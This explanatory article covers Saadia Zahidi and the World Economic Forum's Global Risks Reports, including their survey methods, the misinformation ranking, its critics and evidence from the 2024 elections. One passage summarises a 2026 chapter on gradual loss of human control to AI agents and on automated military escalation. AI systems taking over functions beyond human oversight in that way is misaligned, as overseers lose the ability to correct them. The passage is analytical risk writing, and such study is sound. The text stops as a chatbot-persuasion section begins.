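# Saadia Zahidi and the World Economic Forum's ranking of AI misinformation as a top global risk

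## Saadia Zahidi, her reports and the idea of a polycrisis

Saadia Zahidi is a Pakistani-Swiss economist who worked for more than two decades at the World Economic Forum (WEF), the foundation that organizes the yearly meeting of political and business leaders in Davos. As a Managing Director, she oversaw two of its best-known publications, the Global Risks Report and the Future of Jobs Report. In January 2024, the Global Risks Report used a survey of about 1,500 experts to rank misinformation and disinformation as the top risk of the next two years. Much of the press took this for a ranking of misinformation made with artificial intelligence (AI). Zahidi signed the report's preface and presented the result to reporters.

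### The Forum and Zahidi's career

Klaus Schwab, a German engineer and economist, founded the Forum in 1971. It is based in Cologny, outside Geneva, and gets most of its income from large companies' membership and partnership fees. It cannot make rules, so its influence depends on whom it can bring together and what it publishes. According to Xinhua's *Christine Lagarde elected chair of World Economic Forum* (2026), the Forum announced on 4 December 2026 that its board had voted unanimously to offer the chair to Christine Lagarde, the outgoing president of the European Central Bank. She is to start in the second half of March 2027. Until then, Larry Fink of the asset manager BlackRock and Andre Hoffmann of the drug company Roche remain co-chairs.

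Zahidi was born in Lahore in 1980. She studied economics at Smith College in Massachusetts, international economics at the Graduate Institute in Geneva and public administration at Harvard, and joined the Forum as an economist in 2003. She made her name there by founding the Global Gender Gap Report, which since 2006 has scored countries on how far women lag behind men in work, education, health and politics. *Saadia Zahidi*, the biography on the World Economic Forum's website, also lists earlier roles leading its communications, programming and relations with civil society and international organisations. She became a Managing Director in 2018.

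Her main post was head of the Forum's Centre for the New Economy and Society, which she also founded. In *Saadia Zahidi*, a profile for the events organiser Imagination in Action, she listed the centre's subjects as competitiveness and growth, the future of work, education and reskilling, gender parity, social mobility and global risks. The centre therefore produced both the job forecasts and the risk rankings under her direction.

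She has since left the Forum. In July, the International Air Transport Association (IATA, 2026) announced that its board had appointed her Director General from 1 November 2026, the first woman in the post. IATA now lists her at the head of its management. She is still often described online as a Managing Director of the Forum, which is out of date, though she held that title when the risks report of January 2026 appeared and signed the report under it.

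### What the reports are and who speaks in them

Misinformation is false information that people spread without meaning to deceive. Disinformation is false information that people spread in order to deceive. Synthetic content is text, images, audio or video that AI has generated or altered, including deepfakes, which imitate a real person's face or voice. Synthetic content can be accurate, as when a company uses an AI voice for a true announcement, and most ways to spread a falsehood don't require AI. The Forum's survey treats misinformation and disinformation as a single risk, whose name in the severity ranking does not mention AI.

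The World Economic Forum has published the Global Risks Report every January since 2006. *The Global Risks Report 2024* (2024) defines a global risk as an event or condition that would harm "a significant proportion of global GDP, population or natural resources". The report's main source is the Global Risks Perception Survey, in which people from business, government, universities, international bodies and civil society rate a fixed list of 33 or 34 risks. It also draws on other material, which for the 2024 edition included contributions from 55 Forum colleagues, interviews and workshops with more than 160 experts, and a second survey in which over 11,000 business leaders in 113 economies named the worst threats to their own countries.

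The Future of Jobs Report, which began in 2016 and appears every two or three years, is based on a survey of large employers. They state which kinds of job they expect to add or cut and which skills they expect to need, and the Forum turns the answers into worldwide estimates. These estimates are widely cited, usually without mention of the survey. Ni (2026), the head of the staffing firm Adecco in China, writes in *AI is speeding workforce turnover*, an article on the Forum's website, that the Forum found 170 million new jobs "will be created" by 2030 and 92 million displaced, although these figures are based on what employers expected.

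The risks report has a similar but worse problem because it mixes more people's views. A sentence in it may give Zahidi's own view, the drafting team's analysis or the average opinion of the survey's respondents.

Zahidi gives her own views in her signed prefaces, articles and interviews. Readers who have seen the headlines may be surprised by her January 2024 preface, which describes a world facing "a duo of dangerous crises: climate and conflict". She mentions misinformation once, as an example of a risk that can spread in societies already weakened by political and economic troubles. She does not name AI, although she asks whether an "arms race" in experimental technologies could threaten humanity's existence.

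A small team writes the chapters, and Ellissa Cavaciuti-Wishart, Sophie Heading and Kevin Kohler developed the 2024 edition. In its key findings, the World Economic Forum team wrote that foreign and domestic actors "will leverage" false information to widen social and political divides, and that its widespread use may undermine the legitimacy of newly elected governments. In the same passage, the team warned that governments could respond by controlling information according to what they decide is true, but this warning got far less attention. The respondents had rated the severity of the risks and judged which risks lead to which, while the team wrote the account of how an election might go wrong, with help from the experts it consulted.

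The ranking is also not an official position of the Forum. According to a notice at the front of the 2024 report, its findings come from a collaborative process and do not necessarily represent the views of the Forum or all its members. Zahidi (2026) added in *Global Risks Report 2026* that the report "does not offer predictions" and sets out a range of possible futures with the aim of preventing the bad ones. This is a fair description of a survey about perceived dangers, but it fits less well with phrases such as "will leverage", and a reader could understandably have taken the 2024 report for a forecast.

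It is hard to tell from outside how much of the risks report is Zahidi's own work. The Forum's biography lists series that she founded and co-authors, including the Future of Jobs Report, the gender gap reports, the Future of Growth reports and the Chief Economists Outlook, but not the Global Risks Report. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) lists Mark Elsner, Grace Atkinson and Zahidi as contributors in its acknowledgements, but in her preface she thanks only Elsner and Atkinson as the core team that developed it. It seems safest to treat her as the senior editor of the risks report and as an author of the jobs report.

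Marsh McLennan, an insurance broker and consultancy, and Zurich Insurance Group, an insurer, also contributed to the report. In January 2024 Zahidi thanked them as long-standing partners for their contributions "in shaping the themes and narrative of the report". Both firms earn money from other people's concern about risk. This doesn't prove bias, but it is relevant, particularly because she credited them with influence on the narrative and not merely with funding. Both partnerships seem to have ended between the January 2024 and January 2026 editions. The 2026 preface thanks no corporate partner, and the acknowledgements mention the two companies only as the employers of individual advisers, including Peter Giger of Zurich and Erick Gustafson of Marsh.

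### Polycrisis

A year before the misinformation ranking, most readers of the risks report took away the idea of a polycrisis, a set of crises that interact so that their joint harm exceeds the sum of the harms each would do alone. The French sociologist Edgar Morin brought the word into use in the 1990s in *Terre-Patrie*, a book he wrote with Anne Brigitte Kern. They held that no single problem can be put above all the world's others, because the entanglement of the problems is itself the trouble. That view is hard to reconcile with any publication that ranks risks from first to last. Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the European Commission, applied the word to the European Union's troubles in 2016. Adam Tooze, an economic historian at Columbia University, made it popular in 2022 as a name for the combination of pandemic, war, inflation and climate change.

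The Forum took up the idea of a polycrisis in January 2023. A press release for that year's report, which Marsh published as a partner, defined a polycrisis as "a cluster of related global risks with compounding impacts and unpredictable consequences". The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2023* (2023) used the word for a fairly specific scenario. Its third chapter described how separate risks might combine by 2030 around shortages of natural resources, including food, water and energy. A diagram based on the survey put the resource crisis in the middle and linked it to failures of climate policy, loss of biodiversity, conflict between states, economic confrontation, broken supply chains and the cost of living. The Forum therefore presented the polycrisis as something that might develop over the following years, but many who quoted the report used the word for the state of the world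 in 2023.

Zahidi's own usage has been looser. In *Global Risks Report 2023*, Zahidi (2023) wrote of "compounding crises", in which the after-effects of the pandemic were followed by rising carbon emissions as economies restarted, and then by a war in Ukraine that turned food and energy into weapons. She was claiming that one crisis made another worse. Looking back in her 2026 preface, Zahidi described the polycrisis as a situation in which "risks from multiple domains unfold at the same time". This description mentions only that the risks coincide, though elsewhere in the preface she wrote of knock-on effects between systems.

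The word "polycrisis" was less prominent in the 2024 edition, appearing in neither Zahidi's preface nor the table of contents. Instead, she and the team wrote of four "structural forces": climate change, demographic change, the acceleration of technology and shifts in geopolitical power. These slow background changes affect which risks materialise and how well governments can manage them. The older idea remained in one part of the survey, which asked respondents what a given risk might lead to, with the stated aim of showing the potential for compounding crises. Societal polarisation and economic downturn were the most interconnected risks in the 2024 responses, and inequality was the most interconnected in 2026.

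Niall Ferguson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, was unimpressed. At Davos in January 2023 he dismissed the polycrisis as a new name for history taking its ordinary course. There is a good deal to this. The years from 1914 to 1920 brought a world war, revolutions, an influenza pandemic and inflation, and the 1970s had war, an oil shock and stagnation together. If the word means only that several bad things are happening at once, it would have fitted a large part of the past, and it tells a government nothing about what to do. Zahidi's 2026 wording is open to exactly this complaint. (The Forum does not seem to have minded the criticism: Ferguson sits on the advisory board of the 2026 report.)

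The reply is that interaction is a stronger claim than coincidence, and one that can turn out false. Thomas Homer-Dixon, a Canadian political scientist, and colleagues have argued much the same, and define a polycrisis by the causal links between crises in different systems. Suppose a war cuts grain exports during a drought. If the two merely coincide, hunger should rise by about the sum of their separate effects. If they interact, it should rise by more, perhaps because the drought has already emptied the stores that would have covered the lost imports. That difference could appear in data on prices, stocks and hunger, but it is hard to establish because history offers no control group and both crises may follow from some third cause. The question can still be answered, though Ferguson's examples do not settle it. The crises of 1914 to 1920 may well have interacted too, which would mean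 that polycrises are real but not new.

The Forum's reports offer limited help in judging whether the joint harm from connected crises exceeds the sum of their separate harms. The network diagrams record which risks respondents believe to be connected. They are a reasonable guide to where informed people expect trouble to spread, but they do not measure the combined harm. The same limit applies to Zahidi's remark in 2024 that misinformation spreads best in societies already under strain. Her claim is plausible, and it describes the kind of interaction that the polycrisis idea requires, but a survey of perceptions cannot show that it is true.

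### Women, work and AI talent

Zahidi's longest-running subject is women's employment. Her book *Fifty Million Rising* (2018) is about the women in the Muslim world who went out to work between 2000 and 2015, some fifty million according to the title. Its proposal won the Bracken Bower Prize, which the Financial Times and the consultancy McKinsey award to young business authors. She has named technology as one of the things that helped bring women into paid work.

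AI entered this work through the Global Gender Gap Report. For the 2018 edition, the Forum and the networking site LinkedIn counted the site's members who listed AI skills on their profiles and found that 22% were women. The 2023 edition put the share at about 30%, only about four points higher than in 2016. That implies a 2016 share of roughly 26%, which is more than the figure published for 2018, so the method or the definition of AI skills must have changed between the two editions. The rise of four points over some six years is therefore a better estimate than the eight points in five years found by comparing the published figures. It still depends on what people choose to write on their profiles, and if women are more reluctant than men to claim a skill, the true share is higher.

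## What the expert surveys asked and found, 2024 to 2026

In the survey behind its January 2024 report, the Forum asked about misinformation twice. Misinformation came second when the Forum mentioned AI in the question and first when it did not. Much of the press merged the two results.

### Who answered

An appendix to the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* (2024) describes how the Forum ran its Global Risks Perception Survey. From 4 September to 9 October 2023, it surveyed people in its own communities, with whom it already had dealings. It received 1,852 responses and kept 1,490, after removing likely duplicates and responses from people who spent under two minutes on the form or answered only questions about themselves. Many respondents did not finish, and the ranking that made the news comes from the 1,312 who rated the severity of at least one risk over a two-year horizon.

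About 48% of respondents worked in the private sector, 19% in academia, 12% in government, 10% in civil society and 9% in international organisations. The World Economic Forum weighted each person equally, so the private sector had nearly half the total weight. Reweighting the five groups would have changed misinformation's rank little, because it came first or second in all of them. A larger problem, which reweighting cannot fix, is that the sample was not random and left out everyone beyond the Forum's networks. The term "experts" is also generous, because each person could rate every risk on the list, and a banker's view of infectious disease counted as much as an epidemiologist's.

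### Two questions about misinformation

For 2024, respondents chose from a list of 20 risks up to five that they thought most likely to cause a global crisis. Extreme weather was chosen by 66% and "AI-generated misinformation and disinformation" by 53%, ahead of polarisation (46%), the cost-of-living crisis (42%) and cyberattacks (39%). Even this result does not isolate concern about AI, because the list had no entry for false information produced without it. A respondent who feared older kinds of propaganda had to pick the AI entry or write in an answer.

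Respondents rated the severity of 34 risks over the next two and ten years from 1 (low) to 7 (high), and the Forum ranked the risks by their average rating. Misinformation and disinformation came first at two years and fifth at ten. The definition covered persistent false information, "deliberate or otherwise", that spreads widely through media networks and shifts public opinion significantly towards distrust in facts and authority. Because the definition included this shift in opinion, respondents were rating false information that had already changed minds, and their ratings are not evidence of how often that happens. The definition did not mention AI, and harms from AI had their own entry, "adverse outcomes of AI technologies", which came 29th at two years.

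Commercial Risk's *AI-driven disinformation tops WEF's global risk list as elections loom* (2024) is a fair example of how the two results were conflated. The trade publication reported that "AI-driven" misinformation had gone straight to number one and that misinformation had never appeared in the survey before, though it had ranked 16th a year earlier. The "AI-driven" label is partly justified, since the Forum's own team explained the ranking largely by the spread of AI tools. But respondents rated the risks without giving reasons, and the Forum asked for details only from those who gave a risk the top score of 7.

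### What a score of 4.7 means

The World Economic Forum published the distribution of ratings for a few risks. The table shows the percentage of respondents who chose each rating for the two-year horizon.

| Risk (two-year rank) | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and disinformation (1st) | 16 | 15 | 23 | 21 | 16 | 7 | 1 | 4.7 |
| Interstate armed conflict (5th) | 8 | 13 | 20 | 24 | 19 | 12 | 3 | 4.2 |
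| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies (29th) | 5 | 7 | 16 | 20 | 23 | 21 | 8 | 3.6 |

The average for misinformation is (7×16 + 6×15 + 5×23 + 4×21 + 3×16 + 2×7 + 1×1) ÷ 99, or 464 ÷ 99, which is about 4.7. (The percentages add up to 99 because of rounding.) The same calculation gives 3.6 for adverse outcomes of AI.

The risk ranked most severe scored only 0.7 points above the scale's midpoint of 4. About 31% of respondents gave it a 6 or 7, and 24% gave it a 3 or lower. It scored half a point higher than the fifth-ranked risk and about 1.1 points higher than the 29th, an average of 0.04 points per place.

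Among these respondents, misinformation's half-point lead over armed conflict is too large to be just noise. Ratings of misinformation varied by about 1.5 points around their average, and with some 1,300 ratings, chance alone would typically shift that average by about 0.04. But the typical gap between neighbours on the list is also 0.04, so many adjacent ranks are close to ties, and a slight change of opinion can move a risk several places.

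On the ten-year list, adverse outcomes of AI ranked sixth with an average score of 5.3, and lack of economic opportunity ranked 11th with 4.9. Both scored higher than misinformation did when it topped the two-year list. Respondents therefore expected AI to do more harm by 2034 than misinformation would by 2026, though headlines rarely mentioned this.

It is also unclear what the scores measure. The Forum defined severity as impact on populations, the economy or environmental resources on a global scale, and did not ask separately how probable each risk was. By that definition, the ranking does not make misinformation the most probable danger, or the one with the greatest expected harm. But respondents may not have kept to the definition. They were asked for the "likely impact", and they ranked biological, chemical or nuclear hazards 31st out of 34, below inflation (7th) and labour shortages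 (22nd). People thinking only about impact seem unlikely to have ranked those hazards so low. Many respondents probably gave lower scores to risks they thought improbable, in which case the scores mix impact and probability in unknown proportions.

### From 16th to first

Misinformation rose 15 places between the 2023 and 2024 reports, and the Forum changed its list of risks between the two. It added seven risks, including censorship and surveillance, and removed three about failures of governance, including the failure to mitigate climate change. It moved misinformation from the societal to the technological category, and it split adverse outcomes of AI from a broader entry that had also covered quantum computing, biotechnology and geoengineering.

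These changes cannot explain most of the rise. Removing three risks can lift another by three places at most, mergers might add a few more, and new entries could only have pushed misinformation down. The new category did not change the name of the risk, though it may have led some respondents to think of AI. AI itself cannot be compared with earlier years because it had no separate score before 2024.

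So opinion in the Forum's networks probably did change. The most likely cause is OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, which came just after the Forum ran its previous survey in the autumn of 2022. By September 2023, respondents had had access to it for most of a year. The many elections scheduled for 2024 are another possible cause, and the survey cannot separate the two.

### What other surveys found

The Forum's other poll asked business leaders to each pick the five most likely threats to their own country over the next two years. Misinformation came first in India, sixth in the United States, eighth in the European Union, 11th in the United Kingdom and Mexico, 18th in Indonesia and 22nd in South Africa. All of these had elections due by January 2025. The results fit poorly with the idea that misinformation was a common threat to every election that year, but they do not contradict the global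 ranking, because a person can believe that misinformation is a grave danger to the world and a minor one at home.

In 2024, the United Nations (2025) surveyed over 1,100 respondents in 136 countries about 28 risks. It avoided the Forum's ambiguity by asking separately how likely each risk was to harm a large portion of humanity by 2050 and how severe the impact would be if it did. On a measure combining the two answers, misinformation came third with 35.4, behind inaction on climate change (37.2) and large-scale pollution (36.0). AI and other frontier technologies came 17th with 31.0.

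This is the best evidence that the Forum's result did not depend on its membership or wording. It is not fully independent evidence, because the UN also found its respondents through professional and academic networks, whose members tend to read the same newspapers and reports. Misinformation ranked second in Europe and North America but missed the top ten in North Africa and Western Asia. The share of respondents who thought it was already doing significant harm, 84%, was the highest for any risk, so its high rank may reflect likelihood more than severity. According to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's notice *Inaugural Report Identifies AI, Frontier Tech as Top Risks in 2025-2031* (2025), the UN released these results in July 2025 and promised a second edition by December 2026.

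### The rankings from 2023 to 2026

| Report | Misinformation, two years | Adverse outcomes of AI, two years | Adverse outcomes of AI, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 16th | no separate entry | no separate entry |
| 2024 | 1st | 29th | 6th |
| 2025 | 1st | 31st | 6th |
| 2026 | 2nd | 30th | 5th |

Misinformation ranked fifth over the ten-year horizon in 2024 and 2025 and fourth in 2026. Over the two-year horizon, it lost first place to geoeconomic confrontation, the Forum's term for states' use of tariffs, sanctions and similar measures against each other, which rose eight places. This does not show that people worried less about misinformation, since the poll of business leaders placed it among the top ten national risks in 43 countries in the 2025 report and 67 in the 2026 report.

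The one-year results are harder to compare across years because the Forum changed the question. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025) replaced the choice of up to five risks out of 20 with a choice of one risk out of 33, and the new list dropped the words "AI-generated". Misinformation ranked fourth for 2025 and fifth for 2026, with 7%. The drop from 53% in 2024 to 7% does not show a collapse in concern, because respondents in 2024 could choose several risks. The published shares for all 20 risks that year added up to 470%, or 4.7 picks per person, and misinformation took about 11% of all the picks. Comparing that 11% with the 7% is fairer but still rough, since a fifth choice means less than a first.

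Asking respondents to choose a single risk also produces an odd result for AI. The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranks adverse outcomes of AI eighth for 2026 itself but 30th over two years. Eighth place took only 4% of the vote, or about 50 of the 1,302 people in the survey that Zahidi oversaw. That is enough people naming AI as the most likely source of a crisis to give it a high rank on the single-choice question, but too few to move the two-year ranking much, because that ranking averages everyone's answers.

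The press release for Zahidi's 2026 report said that "AI anxiety soars". The severity rankings do not show such a rise over time, since AI moved up only one place at each horizon. In her preface, Zahidi claimed more carefully that AI had the sharpest rise in rank from the two-year list to the ten-year list. The 2024 lists showed a similarly large rise, from 29th to sixth. In all three years, respondents placed the harm from AI well beyond the next two years, so the expected date has moved later with each survey. Zahidi's 2026 team suggested that respondents saw these harms as distant, or had counted them under more current risks such as war or misinformation. The second explanation is plausible, since respondents in 2024 named misinformation among their main concerns about AI.

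### How the reports have treated AI

The reports covered AI long before the survey listed it as a separate risk. The 2013 edition had a chapter on "digital wildfires", false information that spreads quickly online, and the 2017 edition had a section on assessing the risk of AI. In 2024 the World Economic Forum team gave AI a full chapter, "AI in charge", about the few companies that control the supply of chips and models, the countries that might lack access, and the use of AI in weapons. The 2025 edition had no such chapter, and the team warned that the low rank of AI harms should not lead to complacency.

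In the 2026 edition, the team under Zahidi returned to the subject with a chapter called "AI at large". It begins by warning that if companies use AI mainly to replace people, productivity and unemployment could rise together, and cities that depend on office jobs could become a "white-collar rust belt". The team also feared a "lost generation" of people whom governments supported but nobody needed, because a basic income could replace their wages but not their sense of purpose.

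The chapter then discusses loss of control, which the team called "the ultimate threat to societies". They argue that it could happen without a sudden leap in capability, as AI agents and automated systems take over one function after another. Each step looks reasonable, but together they reduce human influence over the economy, culture and government. Using AI agents to develop better ones makes this worse, because the companies in charge could stop understanding their own systems and regulators would have less time to catch up.

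In the most concrete part, on the military, an automated warning system mistakes a missile test for an attack, the other side's system responds, and a crisis that once took days escalates in seconds, before any leader can act. The team expected states to deploy such systems without enough testing because each fears falling behind. They proposed retraining, closer monitoring of labour markets and common minimum safety standards, with cooperation like that governing nuclear and biological weapons.

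The respondents rated only a single line about AI, so none of this is a survey finding. Zahidi also wrote in the preface that the report examines worst-case scenarios. The part on gradual loss of control seems the strongest because it relies on the fewest assumptions about future technology.

### The election forecast and Zahidi's remedies

The Global Risks Report 2024 said that misinformation "may radically disrupt electoral processes in several economies" over two years in which close to three billion people would vote. In its scenario, AI tools let people without special skills produce convincing fakes, and campaigns aim these at particular groups, partly through private messaging services such as WhatsApp, where outsiders cannot see them. Platforms fail to cope with several campaigns at once, voters doubt the result, and unrest follows, up to civil conflict in the extreme case. The report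 added that merely raising the suspicion that something is fabricated could be enough, even without a fake. Each step is possible, but the forecast needs all of them in sequence, and the report gave no probabilities. The tone had changed by the 2026 report, which described deepfakes in the 2024 elections as "still a relatively new phenomenon" that had only since begun to spread and gain influence.

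The Global Risks Report 2024 warned that governments could use misinformation to justify censorship. As evidence, it noted that people had gone to prison in Belarus and Nicaragua for what they wrote online, and that Twitter and YouTube had agreed to remove links to a BBC documentary in India. Respondents drew strong links between misinformation, censorship and the erosion of human rights. Yet they ranked misinformation first among risks over the next two years, and censorship and surveillance only 21st.

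In *How to navigate an era of disruption, disinformation, and division*, an article for Time magazine, Zahidi (2024) wrote that misinformation had taken the top spot "in part" because open access to sophisticated technology could undermine trust in information and institutions. She expected the boom in synthetic content to continue and held that false information and polarisation feed each other. (Her figure for voters was nearly four billion because she included municipal elections.) According to Commercial Risk, she told reporters that three things made "a very potent mix": people could make synthetic content fast, much of it carried no tag or watermark, and most of the public did not know about the danger. She added that economic grievances made it worse.

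In the Time article, she proposed watermarks for AI-generated content, digital and media literacy, new laws on synthetic content, standards for responsible media, and ethical leadership. Her team's 2024 report had already noted that such labels are often invisible to the reader, or appear as warnings that still let the content spread, and that a fabricated campaign video could inflame voters even with a warning attached. Literacy has the most support among survey respondents, who in 2025 saw more potential in public education for misinformation and polarisation than for any other risk, though this is only their opinion about what might work.

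New laws are the hardest case because the team feared governments would misuse them. Zahidi wrote that synthetic content could enable political repression, but she did not discuss how governments could use laws against such content for repression. Two years later, in the 2026 chapter on misinformation, the team under Zahidi again recommended literacy and watermarks, along with policies to help people identify authentic content, but did not repeat her call for new laws on synthetic content.

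## Criticism of the ranking, and the evidence from elections and experiments

The ranking drew ridicule within days. Critics objected that it placed false information above war, invited censorship, and overestimated how easily people fall for false claims. Researchers have since gathered much evidence on how far false content, particularly AI content, affects elections and opinions.

### War, censorship and the word itself

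Nate Silver, the American election forecaster, wrote on X in January 2024 that if the experts thought misinformation was a bigger problem than war, the far bigger problem was that the experts were idiots. The usual reply is that false information makes other dangers worse, including war. The Forum made this argument in its 2025 report, according to The Sociable's hostile account, *Misinformation, polarization amplify armed conflict & climate change* (2025).

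The reply is right about the mechanism, but it does not fully justify the ranking. Suppose false information is responsible for a third of the harm that wars cause over two years. To outrank war, it would also have to cause other harm equal to at least two thirds of war's total. Still, Silver's complaint applies more to the headlines than to the respondents, who scored each risk separately and may have rated war lower because they thought it unlikely.

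Silver also praised an essay arguing that misinformation is not a coherent concept. In a post reproduced in Hot Air's *Experts declare misinformation greatest threat in the world* (2024), he compared the term to blaming "the vapours" for an unexplained illness. Dan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, makes a similar criticism. He argues that most people see little misinformation if the term means outright fabrication. If it also covers anything misleading, including true facts picked to mislead, then it is everywhere, even in respectable newspapers, and nobody can measure it neutrally. The Forum asked about false information, so the first objection applies more to its ranking.

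Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, took the ranking to mean that the greatest threat to humanity was too much free speech and that censorship was the only remedy. Soave (2024) made a more concrete case in *The World Economic Forum Is Begging You To Trust the Science*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason. He wrote that during the pandemic, people who questioned masks, lockdowns or school closures were accused of spreading misinformation, and some lost the right to post on social media. Some experts also dismissed the idea that the virus came from a laboratory as a racist conspiracy theory, although Soave considers it a legitimate line of inquiry.

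Lewandowsky, van der Linden and Norman (2024), in *Disinformation Is the Real Threat to Democracy and Public Health*, called the censorship charge disingenuous, and the Forum's team had warned that governments might abuse the issue. Turley's inference is also poor, because naming a danger does not commit anyone to a particular remedy. But the team's warning only answers a charge about its intentions, since a government that wants to police speech can quote the ranking and leave out the warning. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* makes a later version of the objection. Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, had compared deepfakes of politicians to an atomic bomb, and research on the 2024 elections did not support such fears. How much restriction of speech could be justified depends partly on how much harm the false content does.

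### Are people hard to fool?

Hugo Mercier, a French cognitive scientist, argues that people greatly overestimate how gullible others are. He says people check new claims against what they already believe and weigh the arguments and the reliability of the source. Simon and Altay (2025) apply this to AI in *Don't Panic (Yet)*. They argue that the fear of an AI-driven flood of falsehoods is justified only if AI adds more to false content than to reliable content, the false content reaches people, and it persuades them.

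Felix Simon and Sacha Altay accept the first step for the sake of argument. They think the second is the main obstacle, because attention is scarce and most people rely on a few familiar sources for political news. On persuasion, they cite an analysis of studies with over 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are good at spotting false news and tend to err by doubting true news. They also cite an eight-month campaign that showed about 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 political advertisements each and had little effect on them.

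They add that demand limits false content more than supply does. The people who consume most of it go looking for it, as when opponents of vaccination visit websites that share their views. If they already have more of it than they can read, cheaper production changes little. This seems right for content that people choose, but it is weaker where reliable information is scarce, as Simon and Altay partly concede. (They also describe adverse outcomes of AI as a severe two-year risk in the Forum's 2024 and 2025 reports, though it came near the bottom of both lists.)

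Two articles in Nature in June 2024 disagreed about how serious a threat misinformation poses. Ceren Budak and colleagues reviewed the behavioural research and found that most people see little false or inflammatory content, while a "narrow fringe" with strong motives seeks it out. They wanted platforms to be held accountable for the harm done in that fringe and to share more data with researchers. Ullrich Ecker and colleagues argued that misinformation threatens democracy more than such findings suggest. They pointed to the false claim that fraud had decided the 2020 US presidential election, which millions of people believed and which helped bring a crowd to the Capitol in January 2021.

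These positions are closer than they look, because Budak and colleagues were writing mainly about average exposure and Ecker and colleagues mainly about consequences, and a small, determined minority can do great damage. They differ more on causes. Reducing the supply of the false claim would have helped if the claim created the anger, but if the anger came first, angry people might have found another story. In either case, the claim came from a sitting president and did not depend on AI.

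### Counting the fakes

In 2024, the Forum forecast that false information might "radically disrupt electoral processes" in several economies over the next two years, a period that ended in early 2026. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections. They judged whether anyone had meant to deceive in each case and, for the deceptive ones, estimated what similar content would have cost without AI.

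They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. One California candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. An editor or actor could have imitated each of the other 39 without AI for no more than a few hundred dollars. The best-known fake of the year was a call in President Biden's voice that told New Hampshire voters to stay at home. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, a New Orleans magician made it in 20 minutes for one dollar, but an impersonator could have recorded the same message.

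Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that 78 is surprisingly low and that the database may have gaps. Their cost comparison also works only for single items, because an actor can record one message cheaply but cannot talk separately with each of a million voters.

Simon and Altay collected several estimates of AI's share of the content around recent elections:

| Where | What was counted | AI's share |
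|---|---|---|
| Meta's platforms, worldwide | Fact-checked misinformation | under 1% |
| Logically Facts, a fact-checking organisation | 1,695 fact-checks | 1.35% |
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | about 1% |
| Bangladesh | Fact-checked content | 1.9% |
| United States | Examples logged by the News Literacy Project | about 6% |

The figures are all low, but they leave out any fakes that the people counting did not recognise, and the best fakes are the hardest to recognise. Meta also had an interest in reporting a low number. Its figure is a share of fact-checked items, so a fake that ten million people saw could count no more than one that ten people saw. The Indian figure is better in one respect, because the researchers started from viral messages rather than from messages that someone had reported.

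The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election of July 2024, and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined. It found far more in the US presidential race, though still a moderate number, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*. In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, Stockwell told a parliamentary committee in January 2025 that the institute had no conclusive evidence that such material had meaningfully affected results in 2024. Politicians and influencers spread far more falsehoods by ordinary means, and the people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with their message.

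This kind of monitoring could easily miss a half-point shift in a close race. Simon and Altay are roughly right that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on elections but not subtle ones.

It is also unclear why deceptive fakes were rare. According to *Generative Propaganda* (2025), influencers and political consultants limit their legal and reputational risks by making their use of AI obvious or using it to promote their own side. That explanation has little to do with demand. If a lack of demand kept deceptive fakes rare, they should stay rare, but if fear of fines and disgrace did, they could spread wherever enforcement weakens.

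Ireland's presidential election in October 2025 fell within the forecast's two years and was a hard test of it. Days before the vote, a video imitated the national broadcaster's evening news. According to EDMO Ireland, part of a European network against disinformation, a fake presenter announced that Catherine Connolly had withdrawn and a fake Connolly confirmed it. She won anyway, and turnout was 45.8%, up 1.9 points on the previous presidential election, according to International IDEA, an intergovernmental body. The video may have cost her some votes, but it did not visibly disrupt the election, even though it was convincing, appeared late in the campaign and targeted the winning candidate.

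### Slow damage

Some harms would not appear in an election result. Stockwell reported that some British voters could not tell whether election material was authentic, and that people made deepfake pornography of female politicians, which could discourage women from standing. A profile picture that looked edited started a false rumour that one candidate did not exist, and he received abuse because of it. The Atlantic Council (2024) recounted a viral claim in the United States that genuine photographs of a crowd at a Kamala Harris event were AI fakes, although thousands of people had been there.

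The Forum's team foresaw this in 2024, when it wrote that suspicion could do damage even without a fake. These are anecdotes, however, and Simon and Altay found little evidence of widespread doubt about all information. Studies of single campaigns are badly suited to detecting a loss of trust that takes ten years. Long-running opinion surveys could detect it, but it would be hard to separate the effect of AI from other causes of distrust in the news.

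### Romania's annulled election

Romania is the hardest case for the sceptics. On 6 December 2024 its Constitutional Court annulled the presidential election, two days before the final round. Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider who had declared no campaign spending, had unexpectedly won the first round with about 23% of the vote. Declassified intelligence documents described thousands of coordinated accounts promoting him on TikTok, and influencers who took money without disclosing it. Romania reran the election in May 2025 and barred Georgescu from standing.

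This radically disrupted the election, but the cause is less clear. The court mentioned undeclared funding and the opaque use of digital technologies and AI, while the intelligence documents mainly described covert campaigning. A secretly funded video can hide who paid for it and still present a candidate's opinions accurately. TikTok's recommendation system is a form of AI, but recommending a video is different from fabricating one. Romanian journalists later reported that one of the governing parties had paid for an influencer campaign that ultimately helped Georgescu, which complicates the claim that the operation was purely foreign.

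The court also did not measure how many votes the campaign had moved. It cancelled the election because it thought the process unfair, so the disruption came partly from the response to the manipulation. Romania is at best a partial success for the Forum, which had predicted disruption in several economies. It is also weak evidence for the danger described in the headlines, since synthetic content seems to have played a small part. The Forum wrote only that false information "may" disrupt elections, so its forecast cannot be strictly wrong, but anyone who relied on it for planning would have expected far worse.

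### Chatbots that persuade

The election evidence is mostly about images, recordings and videos. Conversations with chatbots may work differently, and experiments can measure their effect much more precisely.

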